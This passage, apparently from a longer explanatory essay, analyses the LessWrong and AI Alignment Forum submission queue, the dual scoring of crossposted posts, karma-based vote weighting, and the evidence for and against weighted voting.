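3. The submission also enters the review queue. Authors can see which of their submissions are still waiting on their profile page.
4. An administrator accepts or rejects it for the Alignment Forum within three days. The reaction on LessWrong can count as evidence. If several members are already discussing a post there, the administrator will probably accept it.
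5. An accepted submission appears on the Alignment Forum. If the administrator rejects it, the author receives an explanation of at least one sentence, and the LessWrong version stays up.

The published limit of three days is slightly stricter than the three business days the moderator first proposed. Someone who submits a post on a Friday evening should therefore have an answer by Monday evening instead of Wednesday.

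Submissions are published immediately on LessWrong so that even a rejected author gets readers and perhaps some useful comments. The team had resisted having a submission queue because an author might spend dozens of hours on a post, wait days without any response, and then learn that nobody would ever see it. The moderator considered letting authors choose to have a post either accepted to the Alignment Forum or not published at all, but thought this would be messy. A researcher who doesn't want their work on LessWrong therefore can't use the queue.

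The reaction on LessWrong includes the post's score, which a few heavily weighted votes can change substantially. The FAQ gives discussion among members as its example of useful evidence and doesn't say how much attention administrators pay to scores. But a post that drops quickly in LessWrong's rankings will attract less discussion before the three days are up, so votes there may affect the outcome even if the administrator ignores the score.

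The one-sentence explanation is a compromise. Earlier in the 2021 discussion, the moderator estimated that giving feedback on every piece of content would take two or three full-time staff. The person who had complained replied that users would accept a single sentence as long as they knew not to expect more. A moderator can tell an author in one sentence that a post is off topic, but can't explain much about why an argument fails.

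Another commenter suggested letting members work through the queue together, as experienced users do on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The moderator wanted the team to run the queue for a few months first, to understand the problems before asking volunteers to help. The 2021 FAQ leaves the decision with administrators.

### Whether the queue still operates in 2026

The moderator proposed the queue as a trial and warned that the team might drop it if reviewing took too much work. The rules have lasted at least five years. In April 2024, the AI Alignment Forum showed non-members a notice promising a decision within three days and a one-sentence explanation for rejections, and it made the same promises in August 2026. The confirmation people see after submitting, *Congrats! Your contribution has been submitted!*, also included the three-day limit in February 2026.

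This is good evidence that the rules remain in force, but not that administrators follow them. A notice can stay up long after the practice it describes has lapsed, as happened with the vote strengths in LessWrong's FAQ. The team has also neglected Alignment Forum work before, and it now has far more LessWrong submissions to handle. An author who has heard nothing after three days is better off messaging the team, as the moderator advised in 2021 for anyone waiting on a promotion.

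## How a crossposted post gets two scores

LessWrong and the Alignment Forum share one database, so a crossposted post is a single record that the two sites display differently. LessWrong's announcement of the Alignment Forum's July 2018 beta has 35 comments on LessWrong, but only 17 of them appear on the Alignment Forum. Most of those 17 are about equation typesetting bugs. The other 18 include a complaint that the new forum sorted users by status.

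A post's *main score* counts votes from LessWrong users in general, while its *Alignment Forum score* counts only votes from people with voting rights there. An author's karma is split the same way.

| | On LessWrong | On the Alignment Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Post or comment | Main score, plus a smaller Alignment Forum score marked with an omega (Ω) | Alignment Forum score only |
| User | Main karma, plus Alignment Forum karma | Alignment Forum karma only |

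An ordinary LessWrong post that nobody has promoted shows only a main score.

One commenter under the beta announcement described the Alignment Forum as LessWrong with a filter that restricts it to a chosen set of people, and hoped that every user would someday be able to create such filters and scores. The comparison is good, except that a person's vote may also carry a different weight in each score.

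### What "karma from both sites" means

In its launch FAQ of October 2018, LessWrong described a user's main karma as "combining karma from both sites", and the AI Alignment Forum kept the phrase in 2021. The phrase could mean that the site adds a user's Alignment Forum karma to their LessWrong karma, in which case a member's upvote would count twice in the author's main total. It could also mean that the main total covers everything the user has written on either site, with each vote counted once.

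The second reading fits the other rules better. According to LessWrong's FAQ, when someone with Alignment Forum voting rights votes on a crossposted item, both of its scores update. One click therefore changes two separate numbers, and nothing in the FAQ adds one of them to the other when totalling an author's karma. (The FAQ describes votes cast on LessWrong, but a vote cast on the Alignment Forum presumably has the same effect, because the database is the same.)

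Seven comments under the LessWrong beta announcement, six by Habryka and one by another developer, Raymond Arnold, have both scores and allow a rough check. In plain text, the figures after the omega run together as 230 on four of Habryka's comments, 240 on his other two and 120 on Arnold's. 230 is most likely an Alignment Forum score of 2, followed by a main score of 3 and an agree/disagree score of 0, because the last digit is 0 on all seven comments and short replies about software bugs are unlikely to have earned 30 points.

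If that split is right, the four comments are evidence against double counting. Habryka's own normal vote would have added 2 points to each comment's main score, and double counting would have added the Alignment Forum score of 2, for a total of at least 4 before any downvotes. Downvotes could have lowered the total to 3, but probably not on all four comments.

Suppose an author has written two posts. The first is on both sites, and other people's votes have given it 11 points on LessWrong and 5 on the Alignment Forum. The second is only on LessWrong and has received 20 points. The author has 31 main karma (11 + 20) and 5 Alignment Forum karma. If the 5 Alignment Forum points were counted again in main karma, the main total would be 36.

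Every vote on a crossposted post counts toward its author's main karma, so a researcher who writes only for the Alignment Forum still gets a heavier vote on LessWrong posts about any subject. Popular LessWrong posts about subjects other than AI alignment earn their author no Alignment Forum karma.

### Which karma sets the strength of an Alignment Forum vote

Fewer people's votes count toward Alignment Forum karma, so a member usually has much less of it than main karma. The weight of the member's vote in the Alignment Forum score therefore depends on which total the site uses.

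None of the team's published explanations states outright which karma total determines a vote's strength. LessWrong's list of vote strengths refers only to "your karma". The AI Alignment Forum sends readers with questions about voting to LessWrong's FAQ, which suggests that both sites use the same scale but doesn't show which total they use. LessWrong's *Forum Magnum*, the guide to the open-source code that runs the site, covers installation and database work but not how votes are weighted. A programmer could settle the question by tracing the voting code.

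The closest thing to a direct statement about vote strength is a reply under LessWrong's launch FAQ, which said that people whose work had been promoted could start voting on Alignment Forum content "with your AF karma". Taken literally, this means that Alignment Forum karma sets the strength of their votes. But the reply then explained the phrase as meaning that their votes would change the totals, so the writer may only have meant that the votes would count.

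The second karma is meant to reflect what technical researchers think, which also suggests that it, rather than main karma, sets the strength of a vote on the Alignment Forum score. If main karma set the strength, only people with standing on the forum would be voting, but a researcher could gain influence over the score by writing posts popular with general readers on topics such as dating or meditation.

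Arnold's comment adds a little evidence that Alignment Forum karma sets the strength of votes there. The comment was a short thank-you for a bug report, and its figures probably mean 1 point on the Alignment Forum and 2 on LessWrong. It may well have had no votes except its author's own. A developer with at least 1,000 main karma would have given it 2 points on LessWrong, and also 2 on the Alignment Forum if main karma set vote strength on both sites. A score of 1 fits someone with less than 1,000 Alignment Forum karma, as nearly everyone must have had in the forum's first days.

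Alignment Forum karma is therefore more likely than main karma to determine a vote's weight in the Alignment Forum score, though the evidence is thin. If so, established LessWrong users start with little voting weight on the Alignment Forum. Someone with 25,000 main karma whose first comment has just been promoted would have a strong vote worth 10 in the main score and 1 in the Alignment Forum score.

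### A worked example

Three people vote on a crossposted post. A has voting rights on both LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, while B and C have them only on LessWrong.

| Voter | Main karma | Alignment Forum karma | Vote | Effect on main score | Effect on Alignment Forum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12,000 | 800 | Strong upvote | +9 | +5 or +9 |
| B | 300 | None | Strong upvote | +4 | None |
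| C | 1,500 | None | Normal downvote | −2 | None |
| **Total** | | | | **11** | **5 or 9** |

A's vote adds 5 points to the Alignment Forum score if its strength depends on A's Alignment Forum karma, or 9 if it depends on A's main karma. The author gains 11 main karma and either 5 or 9 Alignment Forum karma. LessWrong shows 11 points because the main score counts A's vote only once. Counting it twice would give 16 or 20.

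The post's score also includes the author's self-vote, which doesn't add to the author's karma. An author with 300 main karma gives their own post 4 points, so LessWrong would show 15, but the author's karma would rise by only 11. If the author has voting rights on the Alignment Forum, the self-vote presumably raises the score there too.

A single member can dominate both scores. If A withdraws the upvote, the main score, excluding the self-vote, falls from 11 to 2, and the Alignment Forum score falls to 0. Neither B nor C can change the Alignment Forum score, so readers can't tell from it that C disliked the post.

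The number of votes may not help that reader much. One author noticed that the vote count beside their Alignment Forum post matched its LessWrong vote count, which included votes that didn't count toward the forum score. In this example, one researcher strongly approved and the other two voters weren't part of the forum. If the forum still counts votes this way, a reader would see 5 points from three votes, excluding the self-vote, and might reasonably assume that three researchers mildly approved.

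### Late promotion

A member or administrator may promote a LessWrong post to the Alignment Forum after most of its readers have read it. Members' own work can also arrive late. In the discussion of LessWrong's launch FAQ, a member who commented through GreaterWrong, an alternative interface for the site, complained of having to find each comment on LessWrong afterwards and move it by hand.

Promotion by itself should leave the main score and the author's main karma unchanged, since nobody has cast a new vote. The effect on the Alignment Forum score is less clear, because the team hasn't published a rule. The site could count earlier votes from people with voting rights, or it could start from zero and count only votes cast after promotion.

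The site could recount a post's existing votes when a member promotes it. In the discussion of a 2018 LessWrong update, a developer described a tool that reversed all of a persistent troll's votes whenever the moderators banned one of his accounts, and about 80 of his votes were due for reversal at the time. That tool, like the team's plan to convert old votes to the new scale, required a record of who voted on what. But the ability to recount votes doesn't show that the site does so when a member promotes a post.

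Suppose A, B and C vote as before, but on a post that is only on LessWrong. A member then promotes it to the Alignment Forum, and afterwards D, a member with 3,000 main karma and 300 Alignment Forum karma, gives it a normal upvote. The table leaves out the self-vote and assumes that Alignment Forum karma sets the strength of votes there.

| Stage | Main score | Alignment Forum score if earlier votes count | Alignment Forum score if they don't |
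|---|---|---|---|
| Before promotion | 11 | Not shown | Not shown |
| Just after promotion | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| After D's vote | 13 | 6 | 1 |

The author ends up with 13 main karma in both cases, but with 6 Alignment Forum karma in one and 1 in the other. The difference could matter to a non-member who hopes to join, because the founders meant members' votes to help identify candidates.

If earlier votes don't count, A could probably restore the missing 5 points by withdrawing the upvote and casting it again, but few people would think to do this for a post they read weeks ago. Posts that many members had upvoted on LessWrong before anyone promoted them would lose the most points, so some of the posts most popular with researchers could have unusually low scores on the Alignment Forum.

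### Reading a gap between the scores

A post can have 60 points on LessWrong and 12 on the Alignment Forum even if specialists and other readers agree about its quality, though the gap may also mean that specialists thought less of it.

The gap between the scores has two parts. Let *M* be the main score and *F* the Alignment Forum score. Let *S* be what the votes of people with Alignment Forum voting rights contribute to the main score, and *N* the net contribution of everyone else, so that *M* = *S* + *N*. Then

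*M* − *F* = (*S* − *F*) + *N*

The part in brackets comes from votes that can have different weights in the two scores, and *N* comes from people whose votes don't count on the Alignment Forum. In the three-voter example, with A's vote worth 5 on the Alignment Forum, the gap is 11 − 5 = 6 points. A's vote accounts for 9 − 5 = 4 of those points because it has a different weight in each score, and B's and C's votes together account for the other 2.

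With more voters, the gap between the two scores can become large. If ten members, each with 5,000 main karma and 500 Alignment Forum karma, strongly upvoted a post that nobody else voted on, LessWrong would show 80 points and the Alignment Forum would show 50, even though both scores came from the same ten votes.

A low Alignment Forum score may also mean that few specialists voted. The forum had only 50 to 100 members when the team last published a figure, and most posts probably reach a fraction of them. If a post has 60 points on LessWrong and 5 on the Alignment Forum, the 5 may come from the only member who read it, or from a dozen members who were sharply divided. Comments marked with an omega help tell these cases apart, since they show whether forum members discussed the post and what they thought.

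Late promotion can produce the same gap if the site ignores votes cast before promotion. A post that has been on LessWrong for a month and on the Alignment Forum for a day may have a low score on the latter because most of the members who liked it had already voted. Readers therefore have more reason to be cautious about the gap when an old LessWrong post has little discussion on the Alignment Forum.

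Disagreement is easier to spot when the Alignment Forum score is higher than the main score. Suppose A gives a post a strong upvote and six LessWrong users with no standing on the forum, each with more than 1,000 karma, give it normal downvotes. The main score is 9 − 12 = −3, while the Alignment Forum score is 5. Members' votes usually weigh at least as much in the main score as in the Alignment Forum score, so if members cast only upvotes, only other people's downvotes can make the main score the lower one.

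There is an exception when members disagree. For example, one member might have a strong vote of 10 on LessWrong but only 2 on the Alignment Forum, while another has 6 and 5. If only these two members vote on a post, the first with a strong downvote and the second with a strong upvote, LessWrong shows −4 and the Alignment Forum shows 3.

### Why the two scores tend to agree

Every vote in the Alignment Forum score also counts toward the main score, so two high scores aren't separate endorsements from general readers and specialists. In the three-voter example, A likes the post and the other two voters are split, yet both scores are positive.

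The overlap can create a strong relationship between the scores even when the two groups of voters have nothing in common. As an extreme case, suppose specialists' tastes are completely unrelated to everyone else's, their votes carry the same weight in both scores, and each group's total varies equally from post to post. The correlation between the main score and the Alignment Forum score, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, would be

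1 / √(1 + 1) ≈ 0.71

If the other readers' total varied twice as much as the specialists', it would be 1 / √(1 + 4) ≈ 0.45. To compare the groups fairly, a reader would need *N*, the score from everyone without Alignment Forum standing. LessWrong doesn't show *N*, and a reader can't calculate it by subtracting one score from the other, because the weights may differ.

Alignment Forum members who read a crosspost on LessWrong see the main score before voting, and other readers see the Alignment Forum score, marked with an omega. Either group may vote in line with the other's score, or vote to correct a score that looks too high.

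Posts that began on LessWrong also have a selection effect. They get a visible Alignment Forum score only if a member or an administrator thinks they are worth promoting, so most of the posts that specialists liked least never show one.

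## The argument that weighted votes filter noise

The main argument for giving established users heavier votes is that it makes scores more informative. It has three premises:

- When a post spreads beyond its usual readers, newcomers cast most of the votes, so an unweighted score mostly reflects how far the post has spread.
- Karma records what the community has thought of a person's past writing.
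- People who write well also tend to judge other people's writing well.

If these premises are all true, a vote from someone with high karma is better evidence of whether a post is worth reading, and a score that gives such votes more weight is a better guide. The premise about judging is the hardest to check, and most of the argument depends on it.

### The comparison with Reddit

When a LessWrong user said that strong votes made them trust the scores less, Habryka replied that they should trust the scores more. He said that the most upvoted items in many Reddit communities have little to do with the community's subject. Those items happened to reach Reddit's front page, where many passers-by voted on them. He thought weighted votes made scores more stable and less dependent on what was popular across the internet. He counted this among the biggest benefits of the system, though he accepted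 that it also had costs.

Suppose a post spreads and 300 newcomers upvote it, while 40 regular users with 5,000 karma each think it is poor and downvote it.

| Voting rule | Newcomers | Regulars | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point per vote | +300 | −40 | 260 |
| LessWrong's rule, if the regulars cast normal votes | +300 | −80 | 220 |
| LessWrong's rule, if the regulars cast strong votes | +300 | −320 | −20 |

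The heavier normal vote makes little difference here. The regulars can only outweigh the crowd if nearly all of them use strong votes.

Reddit also differs from LessWrong in size, audience and moderation, so comparing the two sites doesn't isolate the effect of weighting. One defender of weighted votes pointed to the role of moderation in the discussion of *Please don't vote brigade*, an EA Forum moderator's warning against organising other people's votes. The commenter wrote that lightly moderated parts of Reddit tend to be noisy, but that the history forum AskHistorians has excellent material because its moderators are strict. Equal votes can therefore work if someone else filters the content.

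Other EA Forum users have tried closer comparisons. One found the discussion on Reddit's effective altruism community weaker than on the EA Forum, but couldn't tell whether this was because votes there count equally or because the users are different. Another pointed to a Reddit community about spreadsheets that volunteers manage to moderate even though it is roughly three times as active as the EA Forum. Someone replied that a spreadsheet forum doesn't get the surge of visitors that follows a scandal.

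An EA Forum moderator said that weighted votes help keep moderation sustainable, and that he usually agrees when he sees a post voted below zero. His account is relevant evidence, but a moderator may well share the tastes of the established users whose votes count most. Another user pointed out that the account also doesn't show that steep weights work better than gentle ones.

### Fake accounts and cultural continuity

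Weighting should also make fake accounts less useful. The original LessWrong had almost no protection against someone creating many accounts to downvote people they disliked, and one user caused serious trouble this way. Under the current rule, a new account's vote counts for only 1 point, but a thousand such accounts can still move a score by 1,000 points.

Fake accounts could also raise one another's karma. If 101 accounts each posted one comment and upvoted all the others' comments, every account would have 100 karma and a strong vote worth 3. Together they could move any score by 303 points. Moderators review each new user's first post or comment, so they would probably notice. That review, and the power to reverse a banned user's votes, seem to protect the site more than the vote weights do.

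Some defenders care more about preserving the site's culture. One EA Forum user argued that weighted votes stop a large influx of newcomers from changing the site before they learn how it works. A related argument is that experienced users can rescue good work that newcomers misjudge. If five newcomers downvote an unusual but valuable comment, one user with 1,000 karma can bring it from −5 to +1 with a strong upvote.

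The argument from continuity is that the people who built a community should have more say in what it becomes, even if they aren't better judges. A defender of the system appealed to both judgment and continuity when commenting on Czynski's *Weighted Voting Delenda Est*, a post that calls for an end to weighted voting on LessWrong. They wanted people who had proven themselves to have more say than strangers, and described weighting as "a strong bet on the current culture" being healthy. They thought the bet was going fairly well and listed good writers who had arrived and won influence under the new system, though such a list can't include people who left because nobody noticed their work.

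### How accurate a heavy voter must be

The mathematical theory of when some votes should count for more than others goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who in 1785 studied groups choosing between a right and a wrong answer. If each voter is right more often than not and votes independently, a majority is more reliable than one voter and becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows.

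Suppose each newcomer independently has a 55% chance of being right about whether a post is worth reading. A majority of 11 newcomers is then right about 63% of the time, a majority of 101 about 84%, and a majority of 1,001 more than 99.9%. This is a problem for the argument about popular posts, because more votes from independent newcomers make the score more reliable if each newcomer is even slightly better than chance. The argument therefore holds only if newcomers are little better than chance or tend to make the same mistakes.

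Condorcet gave every voter the same weight. In the early 1980s Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush, and separately Lloyd Shapley and Bernard Grofman, worked out the best weights for independent voters of unequal accuracy. If a voter is right with probability *p*, the best weight is proportional to

log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

This follows from how evidence combines. Suppose a comment is equally likely to be good or bad before anyone votes, and a voter is right with probability *p* in either case. That voter is then *p*/(1 − *p*) times as likely to upvote the comment if it is good as if it is bad. When votes are independent, these ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. If each vote is weighted by the logarithm of its voter's ratio, the sum of the weighted votes gives the overall strength of the evidence. Someone who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, because their vote carries no information.

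A newcomer who is right 55% of the time has a ratio of 55/45, or about 1.22. Doubling the weight means squaring the ratio to get 1.49, which corresponds to an accuracy of 1.49/2.49, or about 60%. A tenfold weight requires a ratio of 1.22 to the tenth power, or about 7.4, so the heavy voter must be right about 88% of the time.

The table shows the same calculation for LessWrong's scale. Each percentage is how often a voter with a heavier vote would have to be right to justify that weight, given how often newcomers are right.

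| Vote | Weight relative to a newcomer's | Newcomers right 52% | Newcomers right 55% | Newcomers right 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal vote, 1,000 karma or more | 2 | 54% | 60% | 69% |
| Strong vote, 100 karma | 3 | 56% | 65% | 77% |
| Strong vote, 1,000 karma | 6 | 62% | 77% | 92% |
| Strong vote, 10,000 karma | 9 | 67% | 86% | 97% |
| Strong vote, 25,000 karma | 10 | 69% | 88% | 98% |
| Strong vote, 500,000 karma | 16 | 78% | 96% | Over 99% |

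The case for steep weights is therefore much stronger if newcomers do little better than guess. If newcomers are right 52% of the time, a tenfold weight requires an experienced voter to be right only 69% of the time, which might well be achievable. The required accuracy rises to 98% if newcomers are right 60% of the time, which is implausible for anyone judging blog posts. The 2-point normal vote is easier to defend, since it requires only a modest advantage in all three cases.

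On LessWrong, the weight of a strong vote rises roughly with the logarithm of the voter's karma between 100 and 50,000 karma. If newcomers are right 55% of the time, these weights are correct only if a user's odds of being right double each time their karma grows about fourteenfold. The designers chose the numbers by feel, so there is no particular reason to expect people's judgement to improve at this rate.

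The theory gives some support to having two kinds of vote. A person can be unsure about one comment and nearly certain about another, and their vote should count for more on the second. A user with 25,000 karma might deserve 2 points on most comments and 10 on the few they understand best. But a newcomer's strong vote counts for no more than their normal vote, even when the newcomer is an expert on the subject.

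### When voters share the same opinions

The formula assumes that voters make mistakes independently. Suppose ten users with 10-point strong votes always follow the opinion of one person, who is right 88% of the time. Together they move a score by 100 points, but their votes contain no more information than a single one of those votes. If eleven independent newcomers with 1-point votes, each right 55% of the time, all disagreed with them, the newcomers' votes would together be slightly stronger evidence but would lose by 100 points to 11.

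Partial agreement matters too. Let *r* be the correlation between any two voters' errors, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. The average of *n* equally weighted votes is then only as precise as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. For ten voters and a correlation of 0.3, this is 10/3.7, or about 2.7.

This is the strongest support for the argument about popular posts. If the 300 newcomers in the earlier example all followed the same link and their errors had a correlation of 0.3, their votes would carry about as much information as 3.3 independent votes, and a site would be right to discount them heavily. But if the 40 regulars' errors were equally correlated, their votes would carry only about as much as 3.1. The regulars might still deserve to win because each is a better judge, but adding up their strong votes greatly overstates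 how much evidence they provide.

Established LessWrong users have read many of the same essays, and often each other's, so their errors probably overlap. Voters can also see the current score, and those who vote to move it towards a target are responding to earlier votes.

Shapley and Grofman also considered voters who influence one another or share information. In that case, the best weights depend on how the votes are related as well as on each voter's accuracy. Karma doesn't measure how votes are related, so two users with 10,000 karma each get the same weight however often they agree.

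### From good writer to good judge

Users earn karma for what they write, but the site uses it to decide how much their votes count. *Dynamic Karma and Static Karma* criticised an early plan for weighted voting because a single number shouldn't measure both whether someone's writing deserves attention and how much their vote is worth. One number can measure both only if people who write well also tend to judge other people's writing well.

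There are some reasons to think weighted votes filter noise. A person who has written good posts probably has some idea of what makes a post good. Long-standing users also know what the forum has already discussed. As one EA Forum user pointed out, a newcomer will find it hard to tell whether an idea is new there, and originality is part of what voters should reward.

But someone with good judgment may write very little and so earn little karma. Another EA Forum user was uneasy that his vote counted about three and a half times as much as that of a successful academic he admired, who had been too busy to build up a history on the forum. A single karma score also covers every subject. In the discussion of *Please don't vote brigade*, a critic objected that someone who earned karma by writing about existential risk could use a heavier vote on posts about global health or animal advocacy.

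A defender replied that weights for each subject would be ideal, but that a user with 5,000 karma from global health was probably still somewhat better than a user with 100 karma at recognising good work on existential risk. That is plausible, but the weights are justified only if the difference in judgement is fairly large. The EA Forum adopted LessWrong's scale, which gives these two users strong votes of 8 and 3. If the user with 100 karma is right 60% of the time about existential risk, the user with 5,000 would have to be right about 75% of the time, on a subject they don't write about, to justify the difference in weight.

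One commenter on *Weighted Voting Delenda Est* argued that the benefit of weighting depends on how strongly high karma correlates with good judgement, and its harm on how much valuable work from outsiders it hides. The commenter expected the benefit to be larger and pointed out that Czynski had given no evidence to the contrary. The defenders of weighting hadn't measured anyone's judgement either. Complaints about the quality of LessWrong's posts don't settle whether weighting helps, since the posts might have been worse without it.

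Czynski's own objection is that readers can treat the opinions of well-known users as proof, and that karma gives users influence, which can bring them more karma. This objection would apply even if the users with the heaviest votes were good judges.

### LessWrong's annual review as a test of karma

The filtering argument works only if scores reflect something other than popularity. Around the time of LessWrong's relaunch, one sceptic argued that they don't, because adding up the opinions of people who don't understand a subject won't produce understanding, and every crowd thinks its own favourites are good. Another user replied that if a forum is worth reading, its users' opinions probably resemble the reader's own, so a high score is useful evidence. This reply works for someone looking for enjoyable posts, but less well for someone trying to find out whether the community is mistaken.

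LessWrong's annual review partly tests this argument. Each year, users nominate posts from an earlier year, review them and vote on which have held up best. Pace's *2018 Review* reports that 59 of 430 eligible users voted on 75 posts, and 39 users wrote 120 reviews. Only users with at least 1,000 karma could vote. Each voter had 500 points, and stronger votes used disproportionately more of them, so a person could support many posts mildly or a few strongly.

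In the discussion of *Bounty offered for Analysis of the Results*, a user compared posts' original scores with their review totals and found a correlation of 0.355, or 0.425 after leaving out *Affordance Widths*, which voters marked down heavily. A linear relationship with the original scores therefore accounts for about 13% of the variation in review totals, or 18% without that post. Higher-scoring posts tended to do better in the review, but there were many exceptions.

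The relationship seemed fairly clear up to a score of about 150 and then became unclear. One commenter took this as weak evidence of a cascade, in which popular posts attract more votes because they are already popular. But until June 2018 every LessWrong vote counted at the voter's full strength, which could also have inflated the scores of popular posts.

Other features of the review could have raised or lowered the correlation. Users had to nominate a post before anyone could vote on it, which probably lowered the correlation by excluding most of the weak posts that a score might have identified correctly. The review totals were also noisy, with perhaps 10 to 20 people voting on each post. One person used 465 of their 500 points on a single vote of −30. On the other hand, people were more likely to have read posts with high scores and were unlikely to vote on posts they hadn't read. This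 would have raised the correlation even if the scores were unrelated to quality.

Some of the agreement between scores and review totals may also come from voters' opinions of the authors, which could have affected both. *Affordance Widths* finished the review with −140 points. One of the organisers thought the post was basically sound and that its total mostly reflected voters' dislike of its author, and worried that the review had ranked posts partly by prestige.

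High-karma users have more influence over both ordinary vote totals and review results, so the review is also not an independent check on weighted votes. In the 2018 review, users below 1,000 karma had no vote. The team later admitted them but counted votes from users above that threshold three times as much. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* describes a replacement rule that multiplied each person's review votes by the strength of their strong vote.

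*Voting Results for the 2023 Review* explains that the old threshold gave people with just over 1,000 karma too much power and long-standing users too little. It also calls karma "a pretty messy indicator", so the team didn't want to weight the votes even more steeply.

That review had 408 voters. *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* reports 363 voters and the same weighting. If users with heavily weighted votes liked a post when it came out and still liked it later, it would do well both times. The review can therefore show whether established users stand by their first impressions, but not whether they were right. A better check would be to have outside experts rate posts without seeing the authors' names or the scores.

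The review offers one useful comparison between heavy and light voters, because *Voting Results for the 2020 Review* gives separate results for all 211 voters and for those with at least 1,000 karma. The two lists had almost the same top ten, but voters as a whole put microCOVID first, a tool for estimating the risk of catching COVID-19, while the higher-karma group put a draft report on when advanced AI might arrive first. Alignment Forum voters also strongly preferred the AI report.

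So the weights made little difference to which posts ranked near the top, at least among people interested enough to vote in a review. The disagreement over first place seems to reflect a difference in interests more than in accuracy. Established users care more about AI, so giving their votes more weight moves AI posts up the list whether or not those users are better judges. The comparison is weak evidence about posts that get many votes from outsiders, because few outsiders take part in the review.

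### Broad posts and specialist posts

The EA Forum, which uses the same weighted votes, provides some further evidence. *Karma Police* compared the forum's karma ranking with its Decade Review, in which users scored older posts from −9 to +9 for how valuable they had been. It looked for the review's top 150 posts among the top 371 by karma, adjusted for the forum's growth. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.47, which *Karma Police* considered a passing grade.

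However, more than half of the review's top posts weren't on the karma list, and the author gave each of them a rank of 1,000. The correlation therefore depends heavily on an arbitrary number. It also leaves out posts that had high karma but did badly in the review, which would be evidence that karma can overstate a post's quality.

Two members of the EA Forum's team found that the ten highest-scoring posts of 2022 were all about the effective altruism community itself, although such posts received less than a third of the year's karma. They attributed this to the fact that nearly everyone on the forum has an opinion about the community, while only a few people can judge a technical post on animal welfare or forecasting. Most votes are upvotes, so a post that more people feel able to vote on usually gets a higher score.

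For example, suppose 1,000 readers feel able to judge a community post and 20% of them upvote it, while 100 feel able to judge a specialist post and 60% of them upvote it. If each vote is worth 1 point, the community post gets 200 points and the specialist post gets 60, even though the specialist post impressed three times as large a share of its readers.

Weighting by karma doesn't correct this. If heavy voters are spread evenly across the two audiences, their votes raise both scores in the same proportion. The 2022 posts got their scores under weighted voting. Habryka complained that Reddit scores reflect how many people saw something, and EA Forum scores still depend a great deal on how many people feel able to vote.

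Some EA Forum users didn't see this as a fault. One argued that a high score is useful because ordinary readers can take it as a sign that a post is both interesting and accessible. In her view, posts with high scores are usually good, but many good posts have low scores because they are too technical or few people saw them. The team members largely accepted that scores needn't measure importance. Their main concern was that karma determines the order of posts on the front page, where broad posts displace specialist ones.

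Voters' opinions may also affect scores. *Overall Karma vs Agreement Karma* reports a strong correlation between the EA Forum's ordinary votes and its separate agreement votes. People may be upvoting what they already believe, which would weaken the filtering argument, or good arguments may be persuading them, which would support it. It is unclear from the correlation alone which explanation is right.

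A more direct test is to compare karma scores with what posts achieved. *What is the relationship between impact and EA Forum karma* made this comparison for the first ten posts to win the EA Forum Prize, using one researcher's estimates of their impact. Ten posts are too few to settle much, and because all of them won a prize, they can't show whether karma separates good posts from poor ones.

### Strong votes and self-restraint

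A user's influence also depends on how often they cast strong votes. Suppose a user with 100 karma casts 100 strong votes, each worth 3 points. They move scores by a total of 300 points. A user with 10,000 karma who casts 98 normal votes and 2 strong ones moves scores by 98 × 2 + 2 × 9 = 214 points. The less established user has more influence because they use strong votes more freely. If the user with 10,000 karma also made every vote strong, their total would rise to 900.

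A defender of weighting in the discussion of *Please don't vote brigade* thought that willingness to use strong votes probably affected a person's influence more than karma did. If so, the system gives extra weight partly to good writers and partly to people who feel strongly or don't mind exaggerating, and nobody has argued that people in the second group are better judges.

Restraint may also be unstable, because voters have more reason to exaggerate the more they suspect others of doing so. The LessWrong user who distrusted strong votes compared them to elections in which people rate each candidate on a scale. Voters in such elections can gain by giving their favourites the maximum and everyone else the minimum, even when their real opinions are milder. The user thought something similar had happened on the EA Forum during controversies, when comments that seemed equally reasonable ended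 up with very high or very low scores.

An EA Forum user gave an example of how strong votes can distort a result. Nine people like a comment and give it normal upvotes worth 2 points each, while three dislike it and cast strong downvotes worth 9, 8 and 7. The comment ends at 18 − 24 = −6, although three quarters of the voters wanted more people to see it. The nine could easily have won by casting strong votes too, but they couldn't have known that the other three would.

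The usual reply is that people with heavy votes rarely use them at full strength, and several LessWrong users have said this of themselves. One user, who had stopped using strong votes altogether, thought it unethical to exaggerate their own voice, but said they would lose this inhibition if enough other people did it, or seemed to. Another user disagreed that it was unethical, because the community had granted these heavier votes and intended people to use them.

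The reply is based on a few such self-reports. LessWrong's team could test it by publishing the share of strong votes cast at each level of vote strength, without naming the voters.

If heavy voters are as restrained as they say, their restraint weakens the filter. In the example of the popular post, 40 regulars could counter 300 newcomers only by using strong votes. If they use normal votes out of politeness, the post stays at 220 points.

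## The argument that weighted votes entrench early and prolific users

Critics of weighted voting don't have to deny that some people judge posts better than others. Their complaint is that karma gives extra influence to whoever arrived first or wrote the most, and that these people then reward work that resembles their own. The argument has five steps:

1. A user's vote strength depends on all the karma they have ever received.
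2. Karma doesn't shrink with time.
3. Karma rewards writing a lot as well as writing well.
4. People with strong votes give more karma to the authors they like, whose own votes then get stronger.
5. So the tastes of early users go on shaping what people see, even after most of the readership has changed.

The published rules support the first four steps, with some qualifications. LessWrong tracks recent karma, but uses it only to limit how often people can post. Vote strength depends on lifetime karma, and no published rule reduces that total over time. Scott Alexander, an early LessWrong writer who moved to his own blog years ago, was still ninth on the site's list of top users in May 2026. His 45,469 karma gives him a strong vote worth 10 points.

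Downvotes can still lower a user's karma, so someone who keeps writing things that voters dislike may lose some vote strength. Users who stop writing will usually keep theirs.

An example illustrates the fourth step. Suppose two new authors each publish ten posts, and each post gets ten upvotes. One author's upvotes come from newcomers and are worth 1 point each, so she ends up with 100 karma and a strong vote worth 3 points. The other author's are strong upvotes from users with 10,000 karma, worth 9 points each, so he ends up with 900 karma and a strong vote worth 5 points.

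The last step doesn't follow from the rules alone. Early users' tastes persist only if people with heavy votes tend to agree with one another and disagree with newer readers. If heavy voters' tastes vary as much as everyone else's, much of their extra weight cancels out.

### Two groups with rival favourites

Suppose ten users with 10,000 karma each prefer post A, and thirty users with 100 karma each prefer post B. Each user upvotes the post they prefer and doesn't vote on the other. The table leaves out the authors' own votes.

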